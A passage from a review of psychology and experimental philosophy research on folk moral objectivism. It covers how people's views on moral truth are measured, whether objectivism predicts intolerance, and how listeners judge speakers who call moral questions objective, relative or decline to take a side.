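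Still, Wagner, Pölzler and Wright (2021), in *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*, found a similar pattern with a different question. They asked 213 people about a disagreement within one culture and then, as Pölzler and Wright had done, about one between two cultures. They counted as objectivists only participants who said both times that one person was incorrect. Eighty percent met this condition on whether rape is wrong. But on whether there is a duty to help the needy, only about 22 percent of answers were objectivist, averaged across three kinds of question.

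These results help reconcile the findings of Sousa and colleagues with those of Pölzler and Wright. Pölzler and Wright's participants mostly gave non-objectivist answers, even when the people disagreeing shared a culture, but Pölzler and Wright did not ask them about murder or rape. Most people seem to think that an outsider who disagrees with them about the gravest wrongs is mistaken, but seem not to think so on many other moral questions.

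### Attempts to build better measures

In *Folk moral objectivism and its measurement*, Zijlstra (2019) replaced the single objectivism score with several. Factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, sorted twenty statements into three dimensions that Zijlstra named Independent Truth, Universal Truth and Divine Truth. A second study supported the same grouping. People who scored higher on Universal Truth were more punitive towards those who violate norms, while people who scored higher on Independent Truth were less punitive. A single score would have combined these opposite tendencies.

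But a reliable grouping of answers does not show what people took the statements to mean. Bush and Moss asked people to explain their responses to Zijlstra's relativist statements and found that few had understood them as intended. One participant agreed that there are many equally correct answers about right and wrong because "sometimes there are extenuating circumstances", a point an objectivist could also make.

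Another approach is to teach participants the distinctions before asking about them, but the comprehension checks in Pölzler and Wright's survey show how hard this is. Among the participants whose answers they kept, 97 percent could pick out the definition of a metaethical sentence on the first attempt, but only 69 percent of the online participants and 35 percent of the students sorted all 14 example sentences correctly the first time. When they had to sort sentences by whether they can be true or false, the success rates were 48 and 20 percent. Most people corrected their mistakes on a second try. Pölzler and Wright had also hoped to find out what people mean by moral truth, but they dropped the question because participants in a pilot study badly misunderstood it.

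These checks make Pölzler and Wright's totals better supported than most. They also suggest that people who answer without training often misunderstand the questions. But the training may change people's views, and Bush and Moss doubt that a short survey can teach the distinctions at all.

Explaining the concepts to participants can also bias their answers. In *How to Measure Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2018) criticizes a study in which Wright used "Peanut butter ice cream is delicious" as an example of a sentence that cannot be true or false. Her instructions pointed out that some people enjoy it and others do not. Participants could easily have concluded that there is no truth where people disagree, which would lead them to give fewer objectivist answers about controversial issues.

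Researchers can avoid the problem of training by asking people who already know the distinctions. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* included a sample of philosophers and philosophy students, most of whom also did not believe in objective moral progress, knowledge and error. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for non-objectivist answers, although philosophers' views may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

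Some philosophers reply that none of this matters, because people's real commitments show in how they argue and behave. Wagner and colleagues tried to measure such commitments with an implicit association test, which records how quickly people sort words into categories. Participants pressed one of two keys for words or phrases such as "injustice", "table manners" or "reliable methods". In one round, morality shared a key with social convention and science had the other key, while in another round morality shared a key with science. Researchers infer that people associate two categories if they sort faster when those categories share a key. A second test used personal preference instead of social convention.

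On implicit tests, people associated morality more closely with convention and with preference than with science. The effects were moderate and held even for "rape" and "genocide". But when the same people answered explicit questions about whether rape is wrong, 67 percent of their answers were objectivist. No implicit score correlated significantly with any explicit measure.

Wagner and colleagues advise reading the result only as a measure of how closely people relate the words. Morality, manners and taste all concern how people live, while several of the science terms, such as "searching for correlations", concern research methods. The researchers added the labels "Subjective" and "Objective" to make the intended contrast clear, but judging by the answers of Bush and Moss's 57 respondents, many participants would not have understood the labels that way. The test does not support the idea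 that people are objectivists deep down, but it is too ambiguous to refute it.

### Whether people have a view to measure

Better questions will help only if people already have a view about moral truth. In a 2018 paper, Pölzler raised the possibility that many do not. He quoted the philosopher Neil Sinclair, who imagines asking a woman on a London bus whether torture is wrong and getting a ready answer. If he then asked her whether her judgment corresponds to moral reality, he would expect an "uncomprehending silence". Pölzler had called objections of this kind unconvincing two years earlier, but he now described the problem as fundamental and serious. He suggested recording how quickly and confidently people answer, since someone with a definite view should hesitate less.

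Bush and Moss's 2020 argument is narrower. A person who misreads a question may still have a settled view that a clearer question would reveal, whereas someone with no view has to make up an answer on the spot, and that answer may depend heavily on the wording. Bush's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories*, takes its subtitle from the idea that folk metaethics is indeterminate in this way.

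Wagner and colleagues' explicit questions offer some evidence for this idea. When the same participants were asked about whether rape is wrong in three different ways, the share of objectivist answers was 53 percent when they chose between metaphors for moral truth, 68 percent when they chose between theories, and 80 percent when they judged disagreements. The totals also depended on which questions counted as moral. On the disagreement measure, the objectivist share for morality rose from 45 to 60 percent when the researchers counted only the questions that each participant had classed as moral.

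The answers still showed consistent patterns. People who gave more objectivist answers in one format tended to do so in the others, with correlations between .25 and .52. In every format, people gave more objectivist answers about science than about morality, and more about morality than about taste. This may be partly because they were more certain about some topics, since the scientific questions included the chemical formula of water. Certainty is less likely to explain the answers to the moral questions. Participants were asked whether Martin Luther King was admirably brave, which few Americans would dispute, and only 22 percent of their answers were objectivist.

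Bush and Moss themselves allow that people who cannot follow the philosophical distinctions may still see some moral issues as more like matters of fact and others as more like matters of taste. Sousa and colleagues are also cautious about their own results. People with no theory of what numbers are can still insist that anyone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 is mistaken. Similarly, people who don't believe in moral facts "out there" may still find it absurd to deny that stabbing a stranger is wrong.

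If so, the percentages of objectivists and relativists in these studies are poor estimates of what the public believes about moral truth. The contrast between grave wrongs and contested issues is better supported, because it appears in many studies with different questions. Studies of tolerance are hard to interpret because "one of us must be mistaken" can express certainty as well as a belief about moral truth. Moss argued in *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods* (2017) that surveys capture such details poorly and that interviews would do better.

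## Studies of whether perceived objectivity makes people less tolerant

Goodwin and Darley tested whether people who see a moral belief as objective are less tolerant of those who disagree with it. Participants considered people who disagreed with them about moral issues and said how comfortable they would be with each person as a roommate, what they thought of the person's character, and whether they could ever give up their own belief. To separate the effect of seeing a belief as objective from the effect of being more certain of it, Goodwin and Darley also measured how strongly participants agreed with each moral statement and adjusted for it statistically.

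Participants who treated a belief as objective were less comfortable with the roommate, more likely to say that the other person was "not a moral person", and less likely to think they could change their minds. These differences remained after the adjustment, and a follow-up study with slightly different questions found them again. Goodwin and Darley call such reactions "closed". They reported the same link in 2012 in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*. According to the summary by Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, people judged dissenters less moral and found it harder to imagine interacting with them when they saw the disputed claim as objective.

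The adjustment probably did not fully remove certainty. In the first Princeton experiment, average agreement that robbing a bank is bad was close to the maximum. When most people choose the top of a scale, researchers cannot tell from their answers who is merely sure and who is outraged.

The Princeton students' written explanations suggest a reason for the closed reactions. Objectivists tended to attribute a disagreement to a defect in the other person. One wrote that someone who defended the robbery "obviously has no values". Students who gave less objectivist answers more often attributed the disagreement to different values, for example by suggesting that the other person was a hedonist.

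Wright, McWhite and Grandjean found a similar link in 2014, using issues that participants had classed as moral themselves. According to Pölzler and Wright, people in that study who saw an issue as objective were less tolerant of those who disagreed about it and less comfortable with them. Pölzler and Wright single out the link with intolerance as stably replicated. All three papers they cite for it are by Wright and her collaborators, but Goodwin and Darley and a team in Spain also found it independently.

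### Party supporters and tolerant objectivists

The Spanish team of Viciana, Hannikainen and Gaitán Torres looked for the link in politics. For *The dual nature of partisan prejudice* (2019), they surveyed 1,051 adults from a nationally representative panel. Respondents gave their views on 16 divisive statements, such as that abortion is morally wrong, and said whether two people who disagree about each one can both be right. They then answered the same questions the way they thought a typical supporter of their least-liked party would. To measure prejudice, the researchers asked how much respondents would like a supporter of that party to marry into their family, be their boss, teach their children or live next door, and compared the answers with those about a supporter of their favorite party.

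Respondents who more often said that only one side could be right were more prejudiced, but the link was weak. With the other factors held constant, respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on objectivism scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on prejudice. The figure was 0.28 for how much respondents thought they disagreed with the other party's supporters, and 0.31 for how much more they identified with their own party.

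Viciana and his coauthors also predicted, before collecting the data, that the amount of disagreement would affect objectivists' prejudice more than relativists'. If objectivists dislike dissenters for being mistaken about a fact, they should have little reason to dislike someone who shares most of their views and a strong reason to dislike someone who shares none. The survey did not support this prediction. Objectivists were slightly more prejudiced than relativists at every level of disagreement, and a Bayesian comparison favored the model without the predicted effect by about 46 to 1.

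This counts against the simplest explanation of the link, that people resent dissenters because they think dissenters are wrong. Objectivist answers may instead be one sign that a person is less accommodating in general. The test was fairly coarse, though, because it used each respondent's average over 16 issues and their guesses about what the other party's supporters believed. Averaging could hide a reaction that arises only on the issue people are arguing about.

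Collier-Spruel, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Relativism or tolerance?*, examined how distinct relativism and tolerance are. They wrote a questionnaire for each trait and gave both to more than 3,200 people in nine samples, along with measures of 40 other characteristics. Relativists tended to be more tolerant, but the two traits were related to different characteristics. Relativists tended to be more politically liberal and to give moral values less weight. Tolerance was only weakly related to liberal politics, and more tolerant people tended to give more weight to a broad range of moral values, both liberal and conservative.

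So tolerant people do not seem to care little about morality. In *You can agree disagree or not*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Collier-Spruel and Furr add that 71 percent of people who scored low on relativism scored high on tolerance. That figure depends on where the researchers drew the line between high and low, and without the matching figure for relativists, it doesn't show how much difference relativism makes. But it is evidence against the idea that objectivists are usually intolerant.

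### Conviction and perceived consensus

The most detailed attempt to explain the link began with a dispute in philosophy. Moral abolitionists want people to stop making moral judgments, partly because they think such judgments make people intolerant. Richard Garner, for example, argues that the abortion controversy would be easier to settle if neither side talked about moral rights. Wright and Pölzler (2021), in *Should morality be abolished?*, suspected that people become intolerant because they treat moral questions as objective, not because they treat them as moral.

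Their first study used answers from 159 people recruited online. Participants considered 15 issues. Twelve were behaviors, such as selling children on the internet, helping terminally ill patients to die and getting tattoos. Three were factual claims, such as that the earth is flat. They first classified each issue as a personal choice, a social convention, a moral issue or a scientific fact.

The researchers then used the three-step disagreement measure from their earlier survey. Participants counted as objectivists about an issue only if they said one side was wrong in all three scenarios: a disagreement within one culture, one between two cultures, and one between worlds where God wills different things.

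The tolerance questions covered whether participants would befriend someone who disagreed with them, discuss the issue with that person, take part in a debate about it or seriously consider the opposite view. Participants also said whether they would shame or shun someone who engaged in the behavior, and whether such a person would be "a bad person" or different from them in a way that was "okay". Separate questions covered whether society should prohibit or condone the behavior.

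Participants were less tolerant about issues they classed as moral than about issues they classed as conventions, but only when they also treated the moral issues as objective. When they classed an issue as moral but not objective, their tolerance did not differ significantly from their tolerance about conventions. Wright and Pölzler take this as evidence against the abolitionists.

A weakness of the comparison is that the objective and non-objective groups contained different issues. In the first study, 62 percent of participants were objectivists about selling children and 18 percent about helping terminally ill patients to die. People may be less tolerant of child sellers than of doctors who assist a death because selling children is worse, whatever they think about moral truth.

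Theriault and Young (2018) describe a related statistical problem. When researchers average answers over a few moral statements, their conclusions apply only to those statements, not to morality in general. There were only six issues that most participants classed as moral, so a different selection might have produced a stronger or weaker link between objectivity and discomfort with disagreement. In a commentary, *How does moral objectification lead to correlated interactions?* (2018), Goodwin asks whether this link is predictably stronger for some moral norms than for others.

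Wright and Pölzler next asked whether objectivism predicted intolerance by itself or only through something that accompanied it, either perceived consensus or conviction. They measured perceived consensus by asking participants how many people in their community would agree with them. They measured conviction by how far participants' answers lay from the midpoint when they rated, on a six-point scale, whether the behavior was okay. This captures how strongly participants agreed or disagreed, much like the measure Goodwin and Darley adjusted for, whereas Skitka asks about core moral beliefs.

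Mediation means that the link between two variables runs through a third. Suppose that objectivists, who think there is a correct answer about assisted dying, hold stronger views on it than relativists do, and that people with stronger views are less tolerant. Objectivists will then be less tolerant on average, even if they are just as tolerant as relativists with equally strong views. In that case, strength of conviction would fully mediate the link between objectivism and intolerance. If objectivists were still somewhat less tolerant than relativists with equally strong views, the mediation would be partial.

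Wright and Pölzler fitted a model in which perceived consensus leads to objectivism, objectivism leads to conviction, and all three lead to intolerance. They repeated the analysis in a second study with 251 people and revised questions. The table gives the strength of each link on a standardized scale, with the other predictors held constant.

| Link | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus to objectivism | .23 | .30 |
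| Objectivism to conviction | .47 | .29 |
| Conviction to intolerance | .58 | .49 |
| Perceived consensus to intolerance | .16 | .22 |
| Objectivism to intolerance, directly | .12 (not significant) | .23 |

Multiplying the figures along a path gives the strength of an indirect link. In the first study, the path from objectivism through conviction to intolerance is .47 × .58, or about .27. Adding the direct link of .12 gives a total of .39, so about 70 percent of the total link ran through conviction. In the second study, the indirect link of .14 and the direct link of .23 give a similar total of .37, but less than 40 percent of it ran through conviction.

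The studies suggest that conviction explains a good part of the link between objectivism and intolerance, but probably not all of it. The first study's direct link narrowly missed significance (p = .07), but with 159 people, its estimate of .12 is compatible with a true value close to the second study's .23. Goodwin and Darley also found that objectivism predicted closed reactions even after accounting for strength of agreement.

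The tolerance questions may also have exaggerated the role of conviction. Many asked about people who engage in the behavior rather than people who merely disagree about it. Strongly disagreeing that selling children is okay is nearly the same judgment as saying that someone who sells them is a bad person. Questions about people who engage in a behavior also miss intolerance toward those who oppose it. A firm supporter of assisted dying who despised its opponents would still look tolerant when asked about doctors who assist a death.

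### Direction of cause

Wright and Pölzler based the direction of the arrows in their model on theory. Each person gave all their answers in a single sitting, and correlations between such answers are compatible with more than one causal explanation. Their model runs from perceived consensus to objectivism to conviction, but strong feeling could instead make people see an issue as objective, which could then make them assume that others agree. A model with this reverse order would fit the data exactly as well. Both models imply that consensus and conviction are unrelated among people with the same view of moral truth, and the fit statistics test only that implication. Wright and Pölzler tried several other models and kept the one that fitted best, but comparing fit cannot show which of these two orders is correct.

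Intolerance might also lead people to see a moral question as objective. Someone who cannot bear the thought of a neighbor taking part in an assisted death may conclude that the neighbor must be wrong. Pölzler and Wright think the influence runs both ways. Moss et al. propose that people may also call a question objective partly to signal that they will not tolerate the other answer.

A third possibility is that some trait makes people both more objectivist and less tolerant. In Wright and Pölzler's third study, of 100 people, participants who scored higher on a humility questionnaire were less objectivist and had weaker convictions. They were also less intolerant, even about issues they treated as objective. The researchers present humility as a remedy for the intolerance that accompanies objectivism, but differences in humility could also explain why objectivism and intolerance go together.

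Goodwin and Darley used a puzzle to find another candidate. Five blocks are stacked, the second from the top is green, and the fourth is not. Is a green block definitely on top of a non-green one? The answer is yes, because if the third block is green, it rests on the non-green fourth, and if it isn't, the green second block rests on it. Many people are tempted to say they can't tell, because they don't know the third block's color.

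People who solved the puzzle gave fewer objectivist answers to moral questions, with a correlation of .36, but not to questions of taste. Goodwin and Darley suggest that people who habitually work through alternatives also think of more reasons why someone might disagree with them. The same habit could plausibly make them more patient with those who do. In a follow-up study with several such puzzles, the correlation was .59 among participants told to answer the moral questions by gut feeling and .05 among those told to be analytic. The researchers had not predicted this difference and could not explain it.

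### Experiments that change people's answers

Researchers can learn more from experiments, and the first link in Wright and Pölzler's model has the best experimental support. Goodwin and Darley made students more objectivist by telling them that most of their peers agreed with a moral statement. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), found that people use consensus to infer whether a moral claim is universally true. People were more likely to treat a claim as universal when told that a vast majority accepted it than when told that a bare majority did.

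Ayars and Nichols argue that it is reasonable to infer from near-universal agreement on a moral claim that its truth doesn't vary from person to person. People agree about the height of a door because it is the same for everyone, while their opinions of cilantro vary because its taste depends on the taster. Agreement on a moral claim is therefore some evidence that its truth is the same for everyone, though it is weak evidence if everyone learned the claim from the same source. Their experiments concern whether moral truth is universal or relative, so they show less about whether people think it is independent of human attitudes.

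Changing perceived consensus cannot by itself show how objectivism affects tolerance, because perceived consensus also predicted intolerance directly in both of Wright and Pölzler's larger studies. People who learned that everyone agreed with them might become less tolerant because they now saw dissenters as outsiders, rather than because their view of moral truth had changed.

In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity* (2017), Fisher, Knobe and colleagues paired participants who held opposing views on issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and had them argue in an online chat room for four minutes on each of three topics. They told some pairs to outperform each other and others to learn as much as they could. After each exchange, participants privately rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that "at least one side must be wrong". The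 average was 4.24 among those told to outperform each other and 3.39 among those told to learn, a difference of half a standard deviation.

A separate group of 100 people who rated the topics without arguing averaged 4.44, close to the competitive group. So arguing to win seems to have had little effect on people's answers, while arguing to learn lowered them. People considering a public controversy may already have the mindset of someone who wants to win.

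Fisher and his coauthors then checked several other explanations. In their second experiment, 213 participants prepared for an exchange that never took place, and the difference appeared again but was smaller. Participants who expected to compete were no more confident of their own views than those who expected to cooperate, so this is a rare experiment that separates how certain people are from whether they think an issue has a single right answer.

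A third experiment addressed the worry that calling someone "wrong" simply sounds uncooperative by asking 250 people whether there was an "objectively true answer". Those expecting to compete still scored higher, at 5.33 against 4.85. The effect persisted in a final experiment in which the researchers assured participants that their ratings were anonymous. Having participants answer questions from an opponent's point of view made no difference, so objectivism apparently weakens when people want to learn from opponents, not when they only imagine what opponents think.

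These results favor the view that openness towards opponents leads people to give less objectivist answers. The researchers measured participants' views about truth but not their tolerance, so the experiments don't show whether objectivism also reduces openness. The effect appeared in all four experiments that compared the two ways of arguing, but a single team ran them all, mostly with American adults recruited online.

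A randomized comparison in Wright and Pölzler's second study deserves more attention than they give it. Half of the participants judged only disagreements, while the other half first considered two people who agreed. Those who saw only disagreements gave more objectivist answers and were less tolerant. The difference in tolerance remained when the researchers controlled for objectivism, so objectivism did not fully explain it. Thinking about disagreement may itself make people less tolerant. But the two versions also used different rules for classifying people as objectivists, which makes the difference in objectivism hard to interpret.

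To test whether objectivism causes intolerance, researchers would have to change people's view of moral truth and then measure their tolerance. Two well-known sets of experiments tried to change people's view but measured outcomes other than tolerance. Rai and Holyoak prompted people to think of morality in either objectivist or relativist terms. Pölzler and Wright report that those given the objectivist prompt were less likely to cheat in a lottery and less willing to say they would steal. Young and Durwin found that an objectivist prompt made people more likely to give to charity.

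The two results suggest that people who think morality is objective hold themselves to its demands more strictly. Such people might also hold others to those demands more strictly, but that is a guess, and neither result shows that objectivism makes people intolerant. Pölzler and Wright do not single out either result as stably replicated.

### Closing a question or debating it

In *Thinking about how we think about morality*, an essay for Oxford University Press, Wright suggests why people would treat some moral issues as objective and be intolerant about those in particular. She argues that people have to stand firm against serious wrongs but also be able to revise mistaken moral views, and that these demands conflict. She thinks people manage both by treating some issues as objective and others as non-objective. They leave the non-objective issues open for discussion but consider the objective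 ones closed, so they see anyone who acts differently on those as a transgressor who may deserve punishment.

Her main evidence is that the issues people treat as non-objective tend to be ones society is currently debating, with strong advocates on both sides. She cites a talk in which the novelist Jonathan Safran Foer called the mass production of animals for food a serious moral crisis and also said that people must be allowed to decide for themselves what to do about it.

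If Wright is right, people who give an objectivist answer are partly deciding that the question is no longer open to negotiation. Fisher's experiments support this, since people who had come to learn from an opponent were less inclined to say that one side must be wrong. But the pattern in Wright's evidence has a simpler explanation. People can see that society is divided over assisted dying and infer, as Ayars and Nichols suggest, that no answer holds for everyone, whether or not they want to keep the debate open.

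Wright's later work also conflicts with her claim in the essay that people feel no less strongly about the issues they leave open. In her studies with Pölzler, participants had stronger convictions about the moral issues they treated as objective. Some people, like Foer, do leave open a question they care about deeply, but on average people seem to leave open the questions they feel less strongly about.

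Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, gives a different reason to expect objectivists to avoid people who disagree with them. He proposes that humans came to see moral norms as objective because this helped people who shared cooperative norms deal mainly with one another. In *How does moral objectification lead to correlated interactions?*, Goodwin suggests two further ways this could have worked. On this view, discomfort with a dissenting roommate is part of objectivism's function. But the theory is about how the tendency evolved, and the survey results would look much the same if the tendency had some other origin.

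Other philosophers expect objectivists to be more willing to listen and to continue the discussion. Goodwin and Darley name Francis Snare as one of them. On this reasoning, if assisted dying is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, an objectivist's view could be false, and someone who disagrees may have noticed something the objectivist missed. A person who thinks the dispute is only a clash of preferences would have less to learn from the other side.

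Goodwin and Darley thought this was psychologically implausible, and their data support them, since objectivists were less likely to think they could give up their belief. Wright and Pölzler suggest this is because objectivists tend to assume their own side is right, although objectivism implies only that at most one side of a moral disagreement is. They call this assumption moral smugness, a term they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman. Lenman is sure that wanton cruelty is wrong, but he points out that history is full of people who were just as sure of moral views he rejects.

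Snare's argument may still describe some people. It concerns what objectivists have reason to do, and an objectivist who took seriously the chance of being wrong would have a reason to be tolerant. The tolerant objectivists in Collier-Spruel's samples and the humble ones in Wright and Pölzler's third study show that people can be objectivists and still be patient with those who disagree, though neither study shows that objectivism made them patient.

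The existing scores also do not test the argument properly. Someone can be unlikely to give up a belief and still enjoy debating it. Wright and Pölzler asked whether participants would discuss an issue with someone who disagreed, debate it in public or seriously consider the opposite view, but they averaged those answers with others about friendship, shaming and whether the other person was bad. An objectivist could be eager to argue with a dissenter but unwilling to share an apartment with one, and a single tolerance score would not show the difference.

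## Experiments on how people judge an objectivist or a relativist speaker

A few experiments test what listeners think of a speaker who says that a moral question has one correct answer, or that it has several, whereas studies of tolerance examine how objectivists and relativists treat people who disagree with them. The experiments on listeners are the closest human parallel to users judging a chatbot by how it frames a moral question. The main source is *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies of American adults.

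### Two answers from a man called John

In the first study, 210 people read one survey answer, supposedly from a man called John. The survey had asked whether two people who disagree about a moral issue can both be correct. About half of the participants read that "there can be at most only one correct answer", and the rest read that "each can be correct according to their own moral standards". They knew nothing else about John.

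Participants liked the relativist John much better. His advantage, converted from the reported t tests, was about 1.8 standard deviations for tolerance, 1.0 for empathy, and 0.9 for both moral character and how good he would be as a co-worker, neighbor, friend or partner. Psychologists usually call a difference above 0.8 large.

In the second study, 200 people judged both speakers side by side. They again rated the relativist higher, by 1.1 standard deviations for tolerance, 0.8 for empathy, 0.7 as a social partner and 0.5 for character. These are standard deviations of the difference between each participant's two ratings, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from the first study. Participants also expected the objectivist to be less open to changing his mind and more likely to think they were bad people if they disagreed with him.

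The objectivist's one advantage was that participants in the second study thought he took morality more seriously than the relativist did, by about 0.3. The first study found a gap of 0.2 in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Participants in the second study still preferred the relativist as a person and as company.

Listeners inferred that the objectivist was intolerant, although he neither claimed to know the correct answer nor said how he would treat anyone who got it wrong. The relativist granted outright that the other person could be correct, which sounds generous whatever one thinks of relativism. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of statements and that others might have different effects. An objectivist who added that he might be mistaken could plausibly have been judged much more favorably.

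In the first study, participants also thought the objectivist was more conservative and more religious, each by more than a standard deviation. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 40 percent of workers are atheists or agnostics, compared with 10 percent of Americans, according to research that Moss and colleagues cite. Some participants may have rated the objectivist lower because they took him for a religious conservative, so a more religious sample might like him better.

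Participants may also have interpreted John as talking about different moral issues. In a follow-up, Moss and colleagues had each speaker say that his view applied to all moral issues, but 42 percent of participants still said that at least one speaker believed his view applied only to some. Someone who hears "each can be correct" and thinks only of abortion is judging a much milder claim than someone who takes it to cover murder too.

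Excluding those participants did not change the results, so the misreading did not produce the results. But the remaining participants took an unusual claim literally, and they may differ from ordinary listeners. The 42 percent figure also suggests that many people assume a speaker is a metaethical pluralist because they are pluralists themselves, even when he denies it.

### Allies and opponents

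The third study removed this ambiguity by naming the issue. Moss and colleagues wrote 44 moral statements that ranged from minor to grave and from contested to almost universally accepted. Each of 440 participants gave their own view on four statements, then judged 16 people who had supposedly answered the same questions. For each statement, these were an objectivist and a relativist who agreed with the participant, and an objectivist and a relativist who disagreed. This design separates the effect of a speaker's metaethics from the effect of agreeing with the participant.

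The table shows which speaker participants rated higher and by how much. The figures are calculated from the reported t tests and are given in standard deviations of the ratings after allowing for differences between raters and between issues.

| Rating | Speaker agrees with the listener | Speaker disagrees with the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | Objectivist higher by 0.16 | Relativist higher by 0.27 |
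| Good social partner | No significant difference (0.03) | Relativist higher by 0.47 |
| Empathy | Relativist higher by 0.22 | Relativist higher by 0.52 |
| Tolerance | Relativist higher by 0.69 | Relativist higher by 0.75 |
| Strength of moral belief | Objectivist higher by 0.73 | Objectivist higher by 0.60 |
| Likely to think badly of people who disagree | Objectivist higher by 0.95 | Objectivist higher by 0.99 |

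Participants thought the relativist was the better person when both speakers disagreed with them, and the objectivist was the better person when both agreed with them. These differences were small. Differences in how tolerant the speakers seemed were much larger and hardly depended on whether the speakers agreed with the participant.

When the speaker disagreed with them, even objectivist participants rated the relativist's character more highly. This is evidence against the explanation that relativists simply like other relativists and that the sample contained many of them. When the speaker agreed with participants, objectivists clearly favored the objectivist, while relativists slightly favored the relativist.

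The issue also mattered, mainly when participants judged allies. They favored the objectivist ally most strongly on father-daughter incest, racial discrimination and shooting at a crowd. The more strongly they felt about an issue, the more they preferred an ally who thought it had only one correct answer. Moss and colleagues noticed these patterns after the fact and treat them with caution, but the patterns make sense, because someone who condemns a massacre but adds that people who approve of it can also be correct does not seem like a strong ally.

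None of the speakers said how certain they were, but participants thought the objectivists believed more strongly in their values. Some of the reaction to objectivism may therefore be a reaction to perceived certainty. Separating the two would require testing an objectivist who is unsure of the answer and a relativist who is firmly committed to one, and none of the five studies included either.

### The signalling account

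Moss and colleagues explain their results by proposing that metaethical statements signal whether a speaker will tolerate disagreement. A relativist stance signals that they will, and an objectivist stance signals that they won't. How listeners react depends on whether they agree with the speaker, because an opponent who won't tolerate disagreement is a threat, while an ally who won't can be counted on to defend the shared view. On this account, relativism may keep the peace by ending debate, much as "it's a matter of taste" ends an argument about food, whereas Wright thinks relativism keeps a question open for debate.

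The third study supports the account that the stance is a signal. If it is, its meaning should stay the same for every listener and only its appeal should change, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The researchers had expected the relativist to seem less distinctively tolerant when the speaker was an ally, but that prediction failed, which is part of the evidence for the account.

According to the account, people also choose their metaethical stance partly because of how others will see them. The fourth study asked 352 people for their honest stance on one of 12 issues, and then for the answer that would make them look good to someone who agreed with them and to someone who disagreed. They chose relativism more often for the opponent than for the ally. Their answers shifted from their honest ones nearly three times as much for the ally as for the opponent, so they adjusted mostly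 by sounding more objectivist to allies. When asked whether seeming tolerant or seeming committed mattered more for looking good, 67 percent chose seeming tolerant if the other person disagreed with them, and 21 percent did if the other person agreed.

Because the instructions told participants to try to look good, these answers show that people know how each stance affects a reputation, but not that they act on that knowledge. The fifth study tested whether they do so unprompted. Some of its 1,094 participants were told that a future participant who agreed with them would see and judge their answers, and others were told that the judge would be someone who disagreed. A control group expected no such judgment. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose relativism. With about 365 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points,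 but probably not one much larger than ten.

Moss and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that an anonymous stranger's opinion was too weak an incentive. They also suggest that people may respond to what their society generally thinks of an issue rather than to the person they are dealing with. That explanation would preserve the theory but make it harder to test, since an experimenter cannot easily change what a whole society thinks.

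Earlier findings give the signalling account mixed support at best. It can explain why people give more objectivist answers when they think most others agree with them, since they have more allies to impress and fewer opponents to offend. It can also explain why Fisher and his coauthors found less objectivism among people who were trying to learn from an opponent. But that effect persisted when participants were assured of anonymity and so had nobody to signal to. Moss and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that signals can be sincere, because a person may become more tolerant in friendly company and express that by sounding relativist.

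The null result therefore weakens the claim about why people hold their metaethical views, but it does not affect the finding that listeners in each of the first three studies drew strong conclusions about a speaker's tolerance from a single sentence. Listeners could do this even if no speaker intended a signal, since relativists do tend to be somewhat more tolerant and listeners may have noticed this.

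### Speakers who decline to take a side

The relativists in the third study still had a view of their own. Listeners often react badly when speakers withhold theirs. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments with 4,383 participants in which someone avoided taking a side on an issue such as abortion, immigration or gun control.

Listeners tended to assume that a speaker who took no side was hiding disagreement with the audience. In one experiment, a public figure called an issue complex and said they could not take a side. On a scale from -3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative), participants placed the speaker's real view at +1.11 when the audience was liberal and at -0.89 when it was conservative.

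Participants also trusted a speaker who declined to take a side less than one who openly disagreed with them. In another experiment, a businessman considering a run for office was asked whether football players should be allowed to kneel during the national anthem. Among participants who shared his audience's view, trust averaged 3.25 out of 7 when he declined to take a side and 5.01 when he openly took the opposite view. They were no more willing to vote for him when he declined than when he disagreed.

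The distrust extended to decisions about money. Silver and Shaw had 402 people choose a partner for a game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. One candidate had disagreed with them about gun ownership and the other had declined to take a side, and 61 percent chose the one who disagreed. Another 600 people, who could not choose their partner, cooperated about equally often with a partner who had disagreed with them (73 percent) and one who had declined to take a side (71 percent), but more often with one who had agreed (90 percent).

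Giving a reason helped in a further experiment, in which 548 people imagined a new acquaintance joining a group of friends who mostly shared their view on gun control. The acquaintance either opposed the group or said "I'd really rather not take sides on that issue right now", with or without an explanation.

| Acquaintance's answer | Inferred opposition (-3 to +3) | Trust (1 to 7) | Seen as informed |
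|---|---|---|---|
| Openly opposes the group | 1.52 | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declines, no reason | 0.81 | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| Declines, tries not to discuss politics with friends | 0.78 | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declines, sees good arguments on both sides | 0.27 | 4.97 | 4.69 |
| Declines, doesn't know enough | 0.23 | 5.04 | 2.79 |

The acquaintance who saw good arguments on both sides seemed the best informed and was trusted only slightly less than the open opponent. The one who claimed ignorance was trusted about as much as the opponent but seemed uninformed. Silver and Shaw conclude that people object to behavior that seems strategic rather than to moderation. In their last experiments, they found no loss of trust when a speaker seemed to hold a genuine middle position or had no reason to please the audience.

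Ruttan, DeCelles and Adams (2025), in *Indifferent or Impartial?*, studied people who call themselves neutral. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, quotes Adams as saying that listeners judge such people "basically as immoral as someone who holds an opposing viewpoint". In one of the studies, participants rated how moral and ethical a politician was after the politician gave a position on affirmative action. The average rating was 5.41 out of 7 when the politician agreed with them, 3.73 when neutral and 3.54 when opposed. For honesty alone, the neutral politician scored 4.10 and the opponent 5.22. In another of their studies, though, listeners thought a neutral speaker was more moral than an opponent.

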